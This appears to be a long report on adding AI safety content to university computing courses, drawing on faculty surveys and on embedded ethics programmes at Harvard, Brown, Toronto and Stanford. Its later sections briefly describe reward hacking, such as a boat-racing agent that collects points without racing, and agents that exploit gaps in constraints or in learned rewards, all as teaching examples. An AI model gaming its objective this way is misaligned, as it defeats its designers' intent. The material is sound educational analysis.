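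A module is easier to test than a separate course. A large machine learning course often runs in several sections, so the department can give the module to some of them first and then give all the students the same test at the end of their next course. The two studies would show whether students retain anything from a two-session module after several months, which is the main doubt about modules. They would not show that one design is better for all students, because they would measure different populations.

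### Choosing and combining

For most computing departments, a module with graded work in the largest machine learning course is the best first step. It takes little class time, reaches students who would never choose an elective, and builds on mathematics the course already teaches. An elective makes sense once the department has someone who can teach it well. A required separate course suits a specialised AI degree, where every graduate is likely to build AI systems and the degree has enough credits for it.

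Offering both a module and an elective is better than offering either alone if the two fit together. Students who have taken the module in a core course will have already seen a misspecified reward, so the elective can begin with experiments. The module may also interest students who would not otherwise have considered the elective. Harvard has something close to this, with ethics modules in computing courses through its Embedded EthiCS programme and Barak's safety elective, but the modules and the elective cover different subjects.

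If a department offers both a core-course module and an elective, the basics may not be taught in either. The machine learning instructor, short of time, may cut the module because an elective now exists, while the elective's instructor skips the basics because the module is supposed to cover them. The department can prevent this by writing down which topics the core course must keep, and by checking with that course's instructor each year before the elective's syllabus is final.

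## Faculty objections and the crowded syllabus

A department can choose a module and still find nobody willing to teach it. Instructors who decline usually say that their course is full or that somebody else should teach the material. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed several hundred instructors, but they asked about ethics, not AI safety. Most of the objections also apply to safety, though some are weaker there. The objection that the subject is speculative applies mainly to safety, and none of these researchers measured how common it is.

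### What instructors say

Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, surveyed 138 computing instructors, nearly all of them in the United States. Each answered questions about one course, and 42 had left ethics out of theirs. About 17 of the 42 (40 per cent) said that specific barriers had stopped them. The other 25 or so reported no barrier, so they seem to have left ethics out by choice, and more time or training might not change that.

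For *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum* (2025), Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues surveyed 318 American computing educators, 56 of whom had never taught ethics. They asked those 56 why, and about 46 answered. They also asked everyone why colleagues didn't teach it. The table compares the five most common answers to each question.

| Reason for not teaching ethics | Non-teachers, about themselves | Ethics teachers, about their colleagues |
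|---|---|---|
| Limited flexibility in course content | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Other courses should cover it | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| Lack of familiarity with ethics | 32.6% | 51.5% |
| Substantial time commitment | 23.9% | 39.3% |
| Too few rewards or incentives | 19.6% | Not in the top five |
| Ethics seems less important than technical content | Not in the top five | 47.1% |

Nearly half of the ethics teachers believed their colleagues undervalued the subject, yet only one respondent said ethics was irrelevant to computing. Some people may have found it easier to blame the syllabus than to admit they thought ethics unimportant. Still, anyone trying to persuade a colleague should probably offer help with the syllabus before arguing that the subject matters.

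Both surveys probably underrepresent instructors who dislike ethics, because the recruitment messages mentioned the subject. Among Barkhuff's respondents, 82 per cent had already taught it. The surveys are also a poor guide to opinions on safety. Smith and colleagues left "ethics" undefined. Barkhuff and colleagues gave algorithmic bias, privacy and universal design as examples, and later dropped cybersecurity from their list of topics because it did not fit their definition. An instructor who teaches attacks on image classifiers could truthfully have answered that she had never taught ethics.

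### No room in the course

"No time" can mean too few minutes in class or too few hours in the instructor's week. In Smith's survey, 68.1 per cent of respondents agreed that including ethics takes a substantial time commitment from educators, which is largely about the instructor's hours. Limited flexibility, the most common reason in Barkhuff's survey, is more about class time, although it also applies to instructors who have no say over their syllabus. One of Smith's respondents had both problems, and would have to remove a topic or two to make room for discussion and also change the grading.

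The complaint about class time is common even in new subjects with no traditional syllabus. For *Ethics education in the quantum information science classroom*, Meyer, Finkelstein and Wilcox (2022) interviewed six people who taught introductory quantum computing. Five worried that their courses, typically one semester long, already had too little time for the technical content.

Whole degree programmes can also lack room for new material. Polmear, Bielefeldt and colleagues (2019), in *Faculty Perceptions of Challenges to Educating Engineering and Computing Students About Ethics*, analysed interviews with 31 educators chosen for their strong ethics teaching. One said that the state had limited degrees to 120 credits when most of the engineering majors required 132 or 136, so the college was looking for three or four required classes to drop and was not going to add one on ethics. This is a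 strong reason not to add a required course on AI safety, but a much weaker reason not to spend fifteen minutes on it in an existing course.

Master's programmes have a similar problem. Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs* describes a survey of associate chairs and deans at 81 American computing programmes. Of the respondents, 72 per cent thought a master's degree should require ethics, but only 46 per cent said their institution required a course in it. One barrier was that an ethics requirement would displace a technical one.

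The most ambitious reply comes from *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, which Ryan Dougherty of the US Military Academy wrote for a conference in November 2026. It concerns the theory of computation, a dense mathematical course on what computers can and cannot do. Dougherty accepts that theory courses are crowded, but he argues that machine learning, software engineering and introductory programming courses are crowded too and still include ethics. He concludes that time pressure, which applies to every course, cannot excuse any one of them. He suspects that theory instructors who cite lack of time really think their subject is too abstract or too neutral for ethics.

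This argument shows only that theory instructors have no special exemption. If every course is equally full, every course might be right to refuse. The same reasoning would also justify adding accessibility, energy use or technical writing, all of which deserve some attention from computing students. The claim that other courses have found room is also doubtful, since Dougherty himself cites the count by Saltz and colleagues, in which most technical machine learning courses had no ethics content.

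An instructor deciding whether to add safety should compare the first hour of it with the least useful hour already in the course. If a machine learning course spends three sessions on clustering, the third probably teaches students less than a first session on badly chosen objectives would. An instructor who has already cut the course to the essentials may be right to leave safety out.

### A time budget

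Suppose a course has 28 sessions of 75 minutes, or 2,100 minutes in all. The next table shows how much class time each of four ways to add safety content would take.

| Change | Class minutes | Share of the course | Main cost outside class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full session | 75 | 3.6% | Preparing a lecture |
| Four 15-minute inserts | 60 | 2.9% | Preparing four short discussions |
| Ten minutes a week for 14 weeks | 140 | 6.7% | Finding 14 good examples |
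| Rewriting an existing assignment | 0 | 0% | Writing and testing new questions and a marking guide |

Four inserts take less class time than one session, and they put the material next to the technique it concerns. Dougherty recommends this form for theory courses, with ten to fifteen minutes of discussion after the proof of a major theorem. He is right that the discussion doesn't displace the proof, but it does take time from other material. An instructor who adds four inserts and removes nothing will be most of a session behind by the end of term, and will have to rush or drop whatever comes last.

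Ten minutes a week adds up to almost two full sessions over a course, but each slot may be too short for careful work. For *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education*, a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Suresh and Netter interviewed 14 people who taught ethics in AI courses at three private American universities. One interviewee had about ten minutes of a weekly lab and found it hard to ask in-depth questions in that time. Another had one hour with the class and would have preferred two, one to explain the problem and one to discuss how to address it.

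The interviews are more useful for estimating the hours outside class. Some of the 14 instructors estimated that developing a module took five to ten hours, or even a few weeks, not counting class preparation or grading. In one course of about 200 students, two people had about 800 written reflections to read and could not read them all closely. Reading them would take 40 hours, assuming three minutes each. These instructors were hardly typical, since only two were faculty members, the rest were postdocs and teaching assistants, and all were already involved in teaching ethics. A busy professor might spend less time on a module or not develop one at all.

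Rewriting an assignment is therefore usually the least disruptive option. Suppose students already train a model to predict delivery times by minimising squared error, which penalises a parcel that arrives an hour early as much as one that arrives an hour late. In the last question, they try a larger network. The instructor could replace that question with one in which customers mind lateness far more than earliness. Students would measure how often parcels arrive later than predicted by the model with the lowest squared error, then change the loss function to reflect customers' preferences. They would lose some practice in tuning a network, but they would still be doing machine learning. If marking takes two minutes per student, a class of 200 needs just under seven hours.

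Dougherty proposes a version for theory courses that also uses no class time. Students in these courses often practise reductions, which are proofs that one problem can be turned into another. He would have them add a short comment on a real system that depends on such a translation and name something the translation fails to preserve. For instance, a company that treats hiring as a classification problem keeps whatever its loss function measures and discards the rest. He presents this as an ethics exercise, but it is also a good exercise on wrong objectives.

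### What to cut

An instructor who wants a full session on AI safety has to cut something else. In a general machine learning course, one candidate is the full derivation of the dual form of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap. The derivation can take most of a session. Without it, students lose a good worked example of optimisation under constraints, which matters for those who go on to theoretical research, so the instructor should keep it in the notes.

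Cutting a third clustering method or another way of combining decision trees does less harm. Students lose some breadth, but they can learn another variant from a textbook once they understand one. The instructor could also record the tour of a software library, although weaker programmers will then need more help in office hours.

The closing lecture on future directions is the easiest to cut. The instructor should then move everything after the midpoint one session later and teach safety in the gap, because a safety session at the end of the course may become another topic for "if time allows".

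Instructors should not cut the sessions on held-out test data or regularisation to make room for safety content. Students who do not understand how a model can fit its training data and still fail on new examples will struggle with most of the safety material.

### Not my expertise

In Smith's survey, 67 per cent of instructors felt confident that they could include ethics in their teaching, and only 15 per cent did not. Smith and colleagues conclude that a lack of confidence was not a significant barrier for these respondents. Barkhuff and colleagues found that about a third of those who had not taught ethics gave lack of familiarity as a reason. The two findings are compatible because Smith's figure includes many people who were already teaching it. Confidence is also different from competence, and one of Smith's respondents wanted ethics in these courses but worried that the people teaching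 them would do it badly.

Few academics seem to have formal training in teaching computing ethics. In *Evaluating UK academics' perspectives of ethics education within computer science degree programmes*, O'Shea (2024) surveyed 32 British academics, and 91.67 per cent of those who answered a question about such training had received none. According to the text, 75 per cent disagreed that their departments lacked staff expertise, but the table shows that most agreed, and the percentages in that row add up to more than 100. Only about eight people were answering at that point, so neither version would be strong evidence.

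Smith and colleagues reply that machine learning instructors need to learn only enough about the ethics of machine learning to teach it competently, and do not need to read Kant. Dougherty goes further and says that instructors do not need to be authorities on the subject at all. They can pose a question after the theorem and let students do the reasoning, and students learn something from watching an expert admit uncertainty.

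His advice suits ethics better than safety. A class can usefully discuss whether a city should use face recognition without anyone having the answer. But if a student proposes a fix for a faulty reward function, the fix may not work, and the instructor has to be able to see why. She already has the kind of knowledge this requires. Someone who can explain a loss function needs some reading and a few worked examples to teach how one goes wrong, but no training in moral philosophy. Philosophers and trained teaching assistants can help with the ethical questions.

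### Somebody else's course

Almost half of the respondents in Barkhuff's survey who did not teach ethics thought that other courses should cover it. One of Smith's respondents, who taught algorithms, wanted to leave it to philosophers because they have the expertise. Most instructors disagree. In Smith's survey, 71.5 per cent rejected having faculty from departments such as philosophy, rather than computing faculty, teach ethics topics. In Barkhuff's, 57.1 per cent wanted ethics taught both in its own course and across the curriculum, and 13.8 per cent wanted it only in its own course.

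The objection is a good one if students have to take the other course, but often no such course exists or it is optional. Dougherty cites a study of 100 American bachelor's programmes, 55 per cent of which required some instruction in ethics, either in a separate course or within others. At the three universities where Zhang and colleagues did their interviews, computer science students had no required ethics course because the departments had chosen to teach ethics inside technical courses. An instructor there who left ethics to colleagues would have been relying on people who could raise the same objection. The Georgia Tech survey found a similar problem at master's level. Some faculty assumed that undergraduate degrees had covered ethics sufficiently, but programmes lacked full information about what their students had studied.

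Another course that covers safety is even less likely to exist, since a required ethics course may never cover misspecified rewards. If the department's audit finds a course that covers them well, the machine learning instructor can reasonably spend the time on something else.

Asking a colleague about their own course may work better than arguing. One of the quantum computing instructors, whom Meyer and colleagues call Carl, first said that such issues were best left to philosophy departments. The interviewer pointed out that Carl's students were taking his course, not philosophy, and asked whether covering the issues there might have some benefit. Carl said he had never thought of it, paused, and decided that there could be. This part of each interview lasted only 5 to 15 minutes, and at least two of the six instructors became noticeably more open to the idea. They may have agreed partly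 out of politeness, and nobody checked whether they changed their courses, but a similar conversation with a colleague about their own syllabus takes little time.

### Not technical

Just over half of Smith's respondents agreed that some computing topics have no ethical component. Those who left ethics out of their courses often taught algorithms or discrete mathematics, and one said machine learning would be different because its connection to ethics is obvious. Of the instructors who left ethics out, 40.4 per cent thought it distracted students from core concepts, but 76 per cent of all respondents said it did not hurt students' ability to learn those concepts.

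Even the most abstract course offers some opportunities to discuss AI safety. Dougherty's best example is Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has some non-trivial property. He has students apply the theorem to companies' claims that they can verify software, including the "aligned" behaviour of AI systems. The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't prevent an engineer from proving that one particular program is safe or from checking a restricted class of programs. Students should learn that limit together with the theorem, or they may leave the class believing that mathematics has shown AI safety to be impossible.

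The objection that safety takes time from technical material has very little force in a machine learning course, because choosing a loss function and testing a model on unfamiliar data are technical tasks that instructors already teach. It has more force against a lecture made up of news stories. Polmear and colleagues found that students sometimes resist ethics when it seems to take time away from the real subject, and one interviewee said students saw it as a "bolt-on." His department responded by moving ethics into students' design projects.

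### Too political

Georgia Tech reports that some instructors fear ethics brings politics into the classroom. One of the quantum computing instructors had avoided such topics because of political polarisation. Another worried that he would be "helpless" if a student said something offensive to others, because he had no experience of leading discussions.

Dougherty calls this the most serious objection. He distinguishes a political question, about how people should organise their common life, from a politicised class, in which the instructor takes a side in a partisan dispute. He says instructors can avoid politicising a class by asking questions instead of supplying conclusions and by grading the quality of students' reasoning. Several of the teaching staff whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed had the same aim. One teaching assistant noted how easily students adopt the opinions of whoever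 is in charge.

This is sensible advice, but nobody has shown that it works in a large lecture. Dougherty concedes that his case rests on argument and that it remains an open question whether courses become politicised. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* describes a class designed for 18 students, small enough to build the trust such discussions need. In a class of 300, a short written answer is safer than an open debate.

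Teaching safety can avoid some of the political difficulty. Students can find out why a delivery model produces promises that aren't kept without taking a position on race, policing or immigration. But a session on whether governments should restrict AI development is just as political as one on fairness, and needs the same care. Instructors also can't fully control how outsiders see the course. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) describes institutional support for AI ethics teaching as inconsistent and often dependent on political circumstances, citing recent events in the United States. An instructor without tenure may therefore have good reason to begin with the technical material.

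### Too speculative, or soon out of date

Some academics make the more basic objection that AI safety's worst scenarios may never happen. Andrew Ng, who taught machine learning at Stanford for years, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

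An instructor can agree with all three and still teach a safety module. The delivery model and a deliberately fooled image classifier both fail whether or not anyone builds a machine more intelligent than people, and students can reproduce both failures on a laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss accidents and misuse as risks that need managing.

This reply defends only part of the subject. If a module teaches that advanced AI may escape human control, a sceptical colleague is entitled to ask for the evidence, and students should read the sceptics too. For a first module in a core course, it is better to use failures that students can observe and to leave long-term risk to a clearly labelled discussion or optional reading. Some people who work on safety will think this omits the most important part. But a module that most of the department can accept is more likely to survive a change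 of instructor, and it gives students the concepts they need to judge the claims about long-term risk.

The complaint that the material dates quickly is easier to answer, because a lecture on language models dates at least as fast and no one leaves it out for that reason. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees did find it tiring to keep up with new cases, but a module on badly chosen objectives needs only a new example when the old one is outdated.

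### No reward for the work

Instructors who accept every other argument may still decline because the work doesn't help their careers. Nine of Barkhuff's non-teachers cited a lack of rewards or incentives. In Polmear's study, 29 per cent of interviewees described a lack of institutional support, including promotion systems that ignore this kind of teaching. One engineer without tenure, who mentored students on projects in developing communities, said he basically got "a pat on the back" for it, while publications and proposals would earn him tenure. Another said colleagues no longer saw the person who taught ethics as a real engineer.

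Faculty also worry about student ratings, since unpopular material can lower them and departments use them in promotion decisions. One interviewee thought that the consequences faculty fear rarely happen. A department can remove much of the risk by agreeing not to count ratings from the first term of a new module.

Colleagues may matter as much as formal rewards. Smith et al. found that instructors with a professional community for discussing ethics were more likely to teach it. The association was moderate (Cramér's V of 0.376, on a scale from 0 to 1), and it was the only statistically significant difference they found between instructors who taught ethics and those who did not. It doesn't show that joining a community leads people to teach ethics, because people who already teach it have more reason to look for one.

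Smith and colleagues also suggest credit towards tenure, payment or release from other teaching. The right amount depends on how much work the instructor takes on. If a module takes ten hours to write and seven to mark in its first year, a department could cover those 17 hours with extra teaching-assistant time. Release from a whole course would be too much for one module, but about right for an instructor who agreed to write modules for four or five courses and help colleagues teach them.

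## Who writes and teaches the modules: embedded ethics programmes

An instructor who wants a module may not have time to write one, so some universities have set up embedded ethics programmes, which place ethics modules in many technical courses and supply people to write them. Harvard's programme, Embedded EthiCS, relies on philosophers, while Brown's relies mainly on undergraduates. Nearly all of their modules and evaluations are about ethics, but most of the procedure would also work for a safety module, and a few existing modules already cover reward design or alignment.

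### How Harvard makes a module

Embedded EthiCS grew out of two Harvard electives on computing and ethics. Each had 24 to 36 places and, by 2018, 140 to 150 applicants. Grosz, Grant and colleagues explain in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once they had a technical problem to solve. The founders wanted students to practise ethical and technical reasoning together, repeatedly, in courses they were already taking.

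The programme gives each participating course a philosopher, usually an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow. Before term starts, the philosopher and the instructor look for a topic on the syllabus that raises an ethical question. Choosing early gives the philosopher time to learn the technical material. Donohue's *CS 184* (2023) describes a module for Harvard's reinforcement learning course in autumn 2022. Donohue chose to teach reward functions rather than a general session on machine learning because they set reinforcement learning apart from other machine learning.

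The philosopher then prepares a case for one or two class sessions. Donohue's case was a ride-sharing company that lets a reinforcement learning agent set its prices. No such company existed yet, so Donohue had to invent the details. Donohue found that the discussion became too abstract unless students knew the state (what the agent observes) and the action (what it can do). For example, the state could be the number of drivers and waiting riders in each district, and the action could be setting a price.

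Before class, students read short extracts from the political philosopher John Rawls and two news reports, one on wheelchair access and one on higher fares in non-white areas. The session introduced reward functions, then the case, then Rawls's concern for the worst off. The class then applied his maximin principle to the company's prices. This principle favours the option whose worst-off person does best. Suppose pricing rule A is worth 10 points to the average rider and 1 to the worst-off riders, while rule B is worth 7 and 4. An agent rewarded for average benefit would choose A, but maximin favours B.

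The last step is an assignment. Donohue added a question to a regular problem set so that the material would feel like part of the course. Students wrote five to seven sentences on whether one concept of their choice belonged in a just utility function, and whether the least well off would do better under a different one. The philosopher, the course's usual teaching assistants or the students can grade the work, depending on the size of the class.

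Grosz and colleagues also expect the instructor to help design the module, attend the session and take part, count the assignment towards the grade, and mention ethical issues at other points in the course. They say that grading the work and attending the session show students that the module is not optional. They base this on experience and did not compare modules with and without these features.

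### The pilot and its survey

The pilot ran for three semesters and covered 14 courses. One doctoral student wrote the first four modules in spring 2017, and two doctoral students handled 13 courses the following year. The introductory AI module was about machines that make moral decisions, and the machine learning module was about discrimination.

Students filled in a short survey after each session. In the nine courses for which Grosz and colleagues published figures, 80 to 100 per cent of respondents found the session interesting. They were less sure that it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues. In one programming course 98 per cent said it had, but in introductory AI only 60 per cent did. All five published percentages for introductory AI are multiples of 20, so as few as five students may have answered. Grosz and colleagues did not publish figures for the machine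 learning course.

The survey had no test beforehand and no comparison group, so it shows mainly that students who answered liked the sessions. This was still useful to know at the start, because an unpopular module would have been hard to place in a second course. One comment also revealed a practical problem: two courses had covered some of the same material.

By spring 2023, the programme had delivered 125 modules in 47 courses to about 9,500 students, according to Grosz's slides *Embedded EthiCS* (2023). That is an average of 76 students per module. Very large courses need a different format. In CS50, Harvard's introductory programming course, philosophers and the teaching team put short explanations and questions into the problem sets. In an exercise on recovering file data, for example, students also had to describe a case where recovery might violate someone's privacy, according to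 Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it’s possible. Ethically, it’s complicated* (2025).

### Joint teams, student assistants and lone instructors

The University of Toronto started its programme in 2020. The university's *Pilot program embeds ethics into U of T undergraduate CS courses* lists the original team as two computer science professors, two postdoctoral fellows (one a philosopher and one a computer scientist) and a doctoral student in philosophy. Today, according to the university's *People*, the leaders are three computer science professors and an assistant professor who belongs to both the computer science and philosophy departments. Graduate students, mostly philosophers, work with them on the teaching.

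Stanford's programme also began in 2020. Postdoctoral fellows at its ethics centre work with computer science faculty and graduate students on lectures, homework and assessments for the core undergraduate courses, according to Stanford's *Embedded Ethics*. A Stanford job advertisement says the fellows have training in philosophy or computer science. A programme that hires from both fields could add technical safety material more easily than one that hires only philosophers.

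Brown chose undergraduates partly because its computing courses already depended on them as teaching assistants. *A New Model for Weaving Responsible Computing Into Courses* (Cohen, Precel and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, when 13 courses took part. An instructor could ask for two assistants, who drafted questions, wrote handouts and often helped with grading. Brown wanted each course to address ethics several times a term. The deep learning course, for instance, put written ethics questions in every assignment and added a lab on reducing gender bias in language models.

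The assistants knew what other students would find interesting, but they lacked training in ethics, social science and teaching. Most of the instructors had no expertise in the subject either, and each group sometimes hoped the other would supply the ideas. As a result, several introductory courses assigned the same articles on algorithmic bias. In the second year, Brown paid a doctoral student in media studies to advise on content for four hours a week, and its teaching centre began to train the assistants.

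Some instructors write and teach the material themselves. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), in *Embedded Ethics in CS*, report on ethics assignments in second-, third- and final-year courses at Virginia Tech. An instructor can start this way without waiting for a programme. At the 2026 meeting of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, William Rebelsky of Grinnell College spoke about the effects of modules in individual courses. Students can also write modules for other people's courses. At Carnegie Mellon, Dabhi and Goel (2021), in *Ethics Module*, produced a reading list, a timed class plan, slides and an assignment for a class on deep reinforcement learning for robots.

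The next table gives the published costs and reach of each arrangement.

| Who does the work | Published cost | Published reach |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers (Harvard) | Three or four modules a term are about as much work as two discussion sections | 47 courses by spring 2023 |
| Joint team (Toronto) | Stipends of $400 to $1,800 a year for each graduate fellow | Just under 5,000 enrolments in 2023–24 |
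| Joint team (Stanford) | Not stated | Core undergraduate courses, with thousands of students a year |
| Student assistants (Brown) | 6 to 8 paid hours a week for each assistant | 40 courses |
| Instructors alone (Virginia Tech) | Not stated | Courses in three years of the degree |

These costs are hard to compare. Toronto's stipends go to graduate students working as teaching assistants, so the stipends probably supplement their normal pay. The hours worked at Harvard and Brown are more informative. If a discussion section takes ten hours a week over a 14-week term, two sections take 280 hours, or 70 to 93 hours per Harvard module. Two Brown assistants would work 168 to 224 hours on a course over the same term. The Brown assistants cost less per hour than a philosopher with a doctorate and produce material for more of the term, but they need more supervision.

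Even the Harvard figure is far higher than the five to ten hours that some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees gave for developing a module. The Harvard figure also covers teaching the session and usually some grading, and the philosopher may be learning the technical topic from scratch. An instructor who already knows the topic should need less time.

### When people leave or grants end

Toronto's programme has grown from 400 students in its first year to the figure in the table, even though all three junior members of its founding team have moved on, according to University of Toronto's *About Us*. This is probably partly because professors lead the programme, and the university and its department pay for much of it. Departures can also spread the work to other universities. One of the people who developed Toronto's first two modules later set up a similar programme at the University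 of California, Santa Barbara, according to the student newspaper Daily Nexus.

Brown University hires each assistant for one course and one semester, so turnover is part of the design. Brown's *Responsible computing, taught where the code is written* reports that 159 people have held the job since 2019. The programme depends on a director, head assistants and material that improves from one term to the next. Brown has also won outside funding for a shared curriculum handbook, so new assistants should not have to start from scratch.

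Several programmes began with grants from the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a competition run by the non-profit Mozilla. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Embedded Ethics Program* credits the Challenge for its workshops in seven computing courses, including introductory AI. At Northeastern University, a Challenge grant paid for an evaluation of modules.

A grant works well for writing a module or studying its effects, which can be finished in a year or two, but teaching the module costs money every year. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many modules from the Challenge continued after their funding ended. Before spending a grant, a department should decide who will teach the module in the third year and include that person's hours in the ordinary teaching budget.

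Kopec, who directs Harvard's programme, told the Harvard Gazette that the founders once had to work hard to persuade computer science faculty, but that since ChatGPT more of them want modules than the programme can serve. Harvard has helped universities including Stanford and Toronto start their own programmes, and Kopec says a week of training gives a team the tools to begin. The training does not supply staff, however, and Grosz and colleagues warned in 2018 that one philosophy department could not provide enough doctoral students for a whole computing curriculum, because it needs them for its own courses.

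A department with no philosopher available can borrow material. The University of Toronto's *Modules* offers teaching materials under a licence that lets other instructors adapt them for non-commercial use if they give credit and share the result on the same terms.

### What the evaluations suggest about design

The most useful evidence comes from Toronto, though it covers only ethics. In winter 2021, Horton and colleagues added two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to a second programming course. Students argued the position of an assigned stakeholder, such as a health official or a person worried about privacy, and completed a short writing assignment worth 1 per cent of the grade. The researchers surveyed 217 students in this course and 624 in a similar course without the modules.

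Somerset, in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, reports scores out of 42 that combine six questions about interest in ethical issues and confidence in dealing with them. The average rose from 28.14 to 32.39 in the course with modules, and from 27.87 to 28.21 in the course without them. The first gain is 3.91 points larger, or about two-thirds of a point per question, which is a respectable effect for two modules and an assignment worth 1 per cent.

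The researchers did not assign students to the courses at random, and women made up 24 per cent of the students with modules but 38 per cent of the others. The groups' similar starting scores make this less worrying, but students rated themselves, and nobody tested whether they could identify an ethical problem they had not seen before. Self-rated confidence would be a particularly poor measure for a safety module, because a student who feels sure of spotting a faulty reward function and then misses one is worse off than a student who knows to ask for help.

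Horton and colleagues next looked at students who had met modules in several courses. According to the abstract in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, a modest number of modules spread over the degree may be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence, and more is not necessarily better. The founders of Harvard's programme had expected the effect to compound as students met more modules. Both views could be right, because the Toronto study measured attitudes, while Harvard hoped above all to form a habit of reasoning. Attitudes may level off after two or three modules even if students' reasoning is still improving. For a department with little money, the Toronto result is a good reason to start with two or three well-made modules instead of one in every course.

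In a 2024 study, the Toronto team examined whether modules had helped students on work placements. The results suggest that they can, although the researchers call for further assessment. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues at Northeastern found a positive effect on students' moral attitudes, which they report in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. They also concede that the approach has grown in popularity faster than the evidence for it. Most of these researchers were evaluating programmes they helped run.

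Brown's first-year evaluation is the best source on the details of format, although it was small. Cohen and colleagues held focus groups with 12 students and 11 assistants, most of whom wanted the programme to succeed. Many courses had put the new material in assignments and left their lectures unchanged. Some students concluded that the material mattered less, and one said that an ethics problem outside class was "all jokes" but that people paid attention when a professor raised one in a lecture. Students also rushed questions that came at the end of an assignment.

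Another risk is that students skip optional sessions. Lattman's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* describes a Harvard session held two days after a midterm exam, which the professor introduced as a treat. About 50 of nearly 200 students came. An instructor who wants to reach the rest should teach part of the material in a normal lecture and include it in graded work.

### Individual choices and institutions

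Critics argue that such modules teach students to make better personal choices but neglect the institutions that limit those choices. The session Lattman attended spent 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible" and then asked what an engineer should do about a design that would foreseeably cause harm. Lattman wrote that the engineer should not choose it, which seemed obvious. Lattman left without knowing what to do if a manager ordered it anyway. Another student, a member of Harvard's AI safety group, complained that the right answer was usually clear before the lecture began.

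Donohue's assignment shows how this can happen even in a careful module. Students had to consider justice for the least well off, but could ignore competitors' prices and shareholders' demands. That simplification is reasonable for one paragraph of homework, but it removes the main reasons a company might reject the fairer reward function.

Cohen and colleagues make a related criticism, that the word "ethics" can suggest privilege and distance from the communities that technology harms most. They quote a researcher who complained that Harvard's programme used Mill, Kant and Rawls but little Black or disability scholarship. The complaint is partly unfair, since one of the pilot modules compared medical and social models of disability, and Donohue's readings covered disability and race. Still, a reading list about disadvantaged groups does not cover who in a company decides what to build.

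The programmes have several answers. David Malan, who teaches CS50, told the Harvard Gazette that graduates may not feel able to question a manager's request, so he wants them to think about such situations in advance. Alison Simmons, a co-founder of the Harvard programme, replied to Lattman that repeated modules should have an effect, but that what graduates do in industry will show whether they do. Brown includes power in its definition of the subject, but its assistants found large structural questions hard to cover within one technical course, and Cohen and colleagues recommend a stand-alone course as well.

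Brown's goals have become less confrontational. In 2021, the programme wanted students to accept a responsibility to "advocate against unethical product or research decisions". The third goal on its current list is instead to know when to consult other disciplines and the people a system affects. Consulting people is good practice, but it is easier than opposing an employer.

The critics are right about many individual modules. A single class session can't cover corporate power properly, but it can raise the subject. After students have proposed a better reward function, the instructor can ask who in the company could approve the change, what it would cost, and whom an engineer could tell if the answer was no. The same questions belong in a safety module, because finding a dangerous fault before launch does little good if nobody with the authority to delay the launch hears about it.

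### What carries over to safety

Donohue's module comes closer than any other at Harvard to covering reward misspecification. Its first goal was for students to see why a correct reward function matters. The rest is about whose interests the reward should serve. A student could answer the homework question well without considering whether the agent might score highly by doing something its designers never intended.

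An embedded lecture for Stanford's CS221, the introductory AI course, addresses that problem directly. Deng and Rivera, in *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*, begin with a boat-racing game in which researchers rewarded an agent for points, and it found a way to collect them without making progress in the race. They then present two possible remedies. One is constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps safety requirements separate from the reward:

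maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every constraint i

Here π is the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, J(π) is its expected total reward, Cᵢ(π) is the expected amount of one kind of harm, and dᵢ is the most of that harm that people will accept. According to Deng and Rivera, the advantage is that the constraints are explicit, and the drawback is that an agent may exploit gaps in them, just as it exploits a reward.

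The ride-sharing case can show this drawback. Suppose the company's agent must maximise revenue while keeping the average wait for wheelchair users to ten minutes or less. At the normal fare, 100 of them request a ride each day and wait an average of 20 minutes. If the agent triples their fare, perhaps only 20 still request one, and the accessible cars reach them in eight minutes. The policy satisfies the constraint, but 80 people can no longer afford to travel. Students could find this failure in a small simulation and then discuss, as in Donohue's class, what the company owes those riders.

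The other remedy in the Stanford lecture is RLHF, which can capture preferences that are hard to write down as rules. Deng and Rivera warn that people's judgements vary in quality and that a system can exploit a learned reward too. They also ask who gives the feedback and whether their pay is fair. The lecture therefore combines safety and ethics. It adapts some of its content from a tutorial by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

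Philosophers are well suited to another Stanford module, described in *Reinforcement Learning*, which asks whether a chatbot should follow its users' intentions, their preferences, their best interests or what is morally right. For example, an angry employee might ask for help with an insulting resignation letter. The employee intends to send it today, might prefer tomorrow not to have sent it, and may need a reference from the person it insults. A philosopher can help students see why these targets conflict and what would justify choosing one.

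A lab needs staff with different skills than a discussion does. In a robustness exercise, students might alter images slightly to make a classifier fail. If one student's attack has no effect, the model may be robust or the student's code may have a bug, and somebody on the teaching team has to be able to tell which. One student told Lattman that the module in his machine learning course seemed unrelated to the course, and that many of Harvard's philosophers had a noticeable gap in their technical knowledge. Such a gap would be a bigger problem in a lab than in a discussion.

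For a first safety module, a department should hire a doctoral student in machine learning to write the exercise with the instructor, and ask a philosopher to help with any session on values. Undergraduates who have recently taken the course can test the exercise and help in the lab, as Brown's assistants do. The instructor, who already knows the mathematics, should still teach part of the session.

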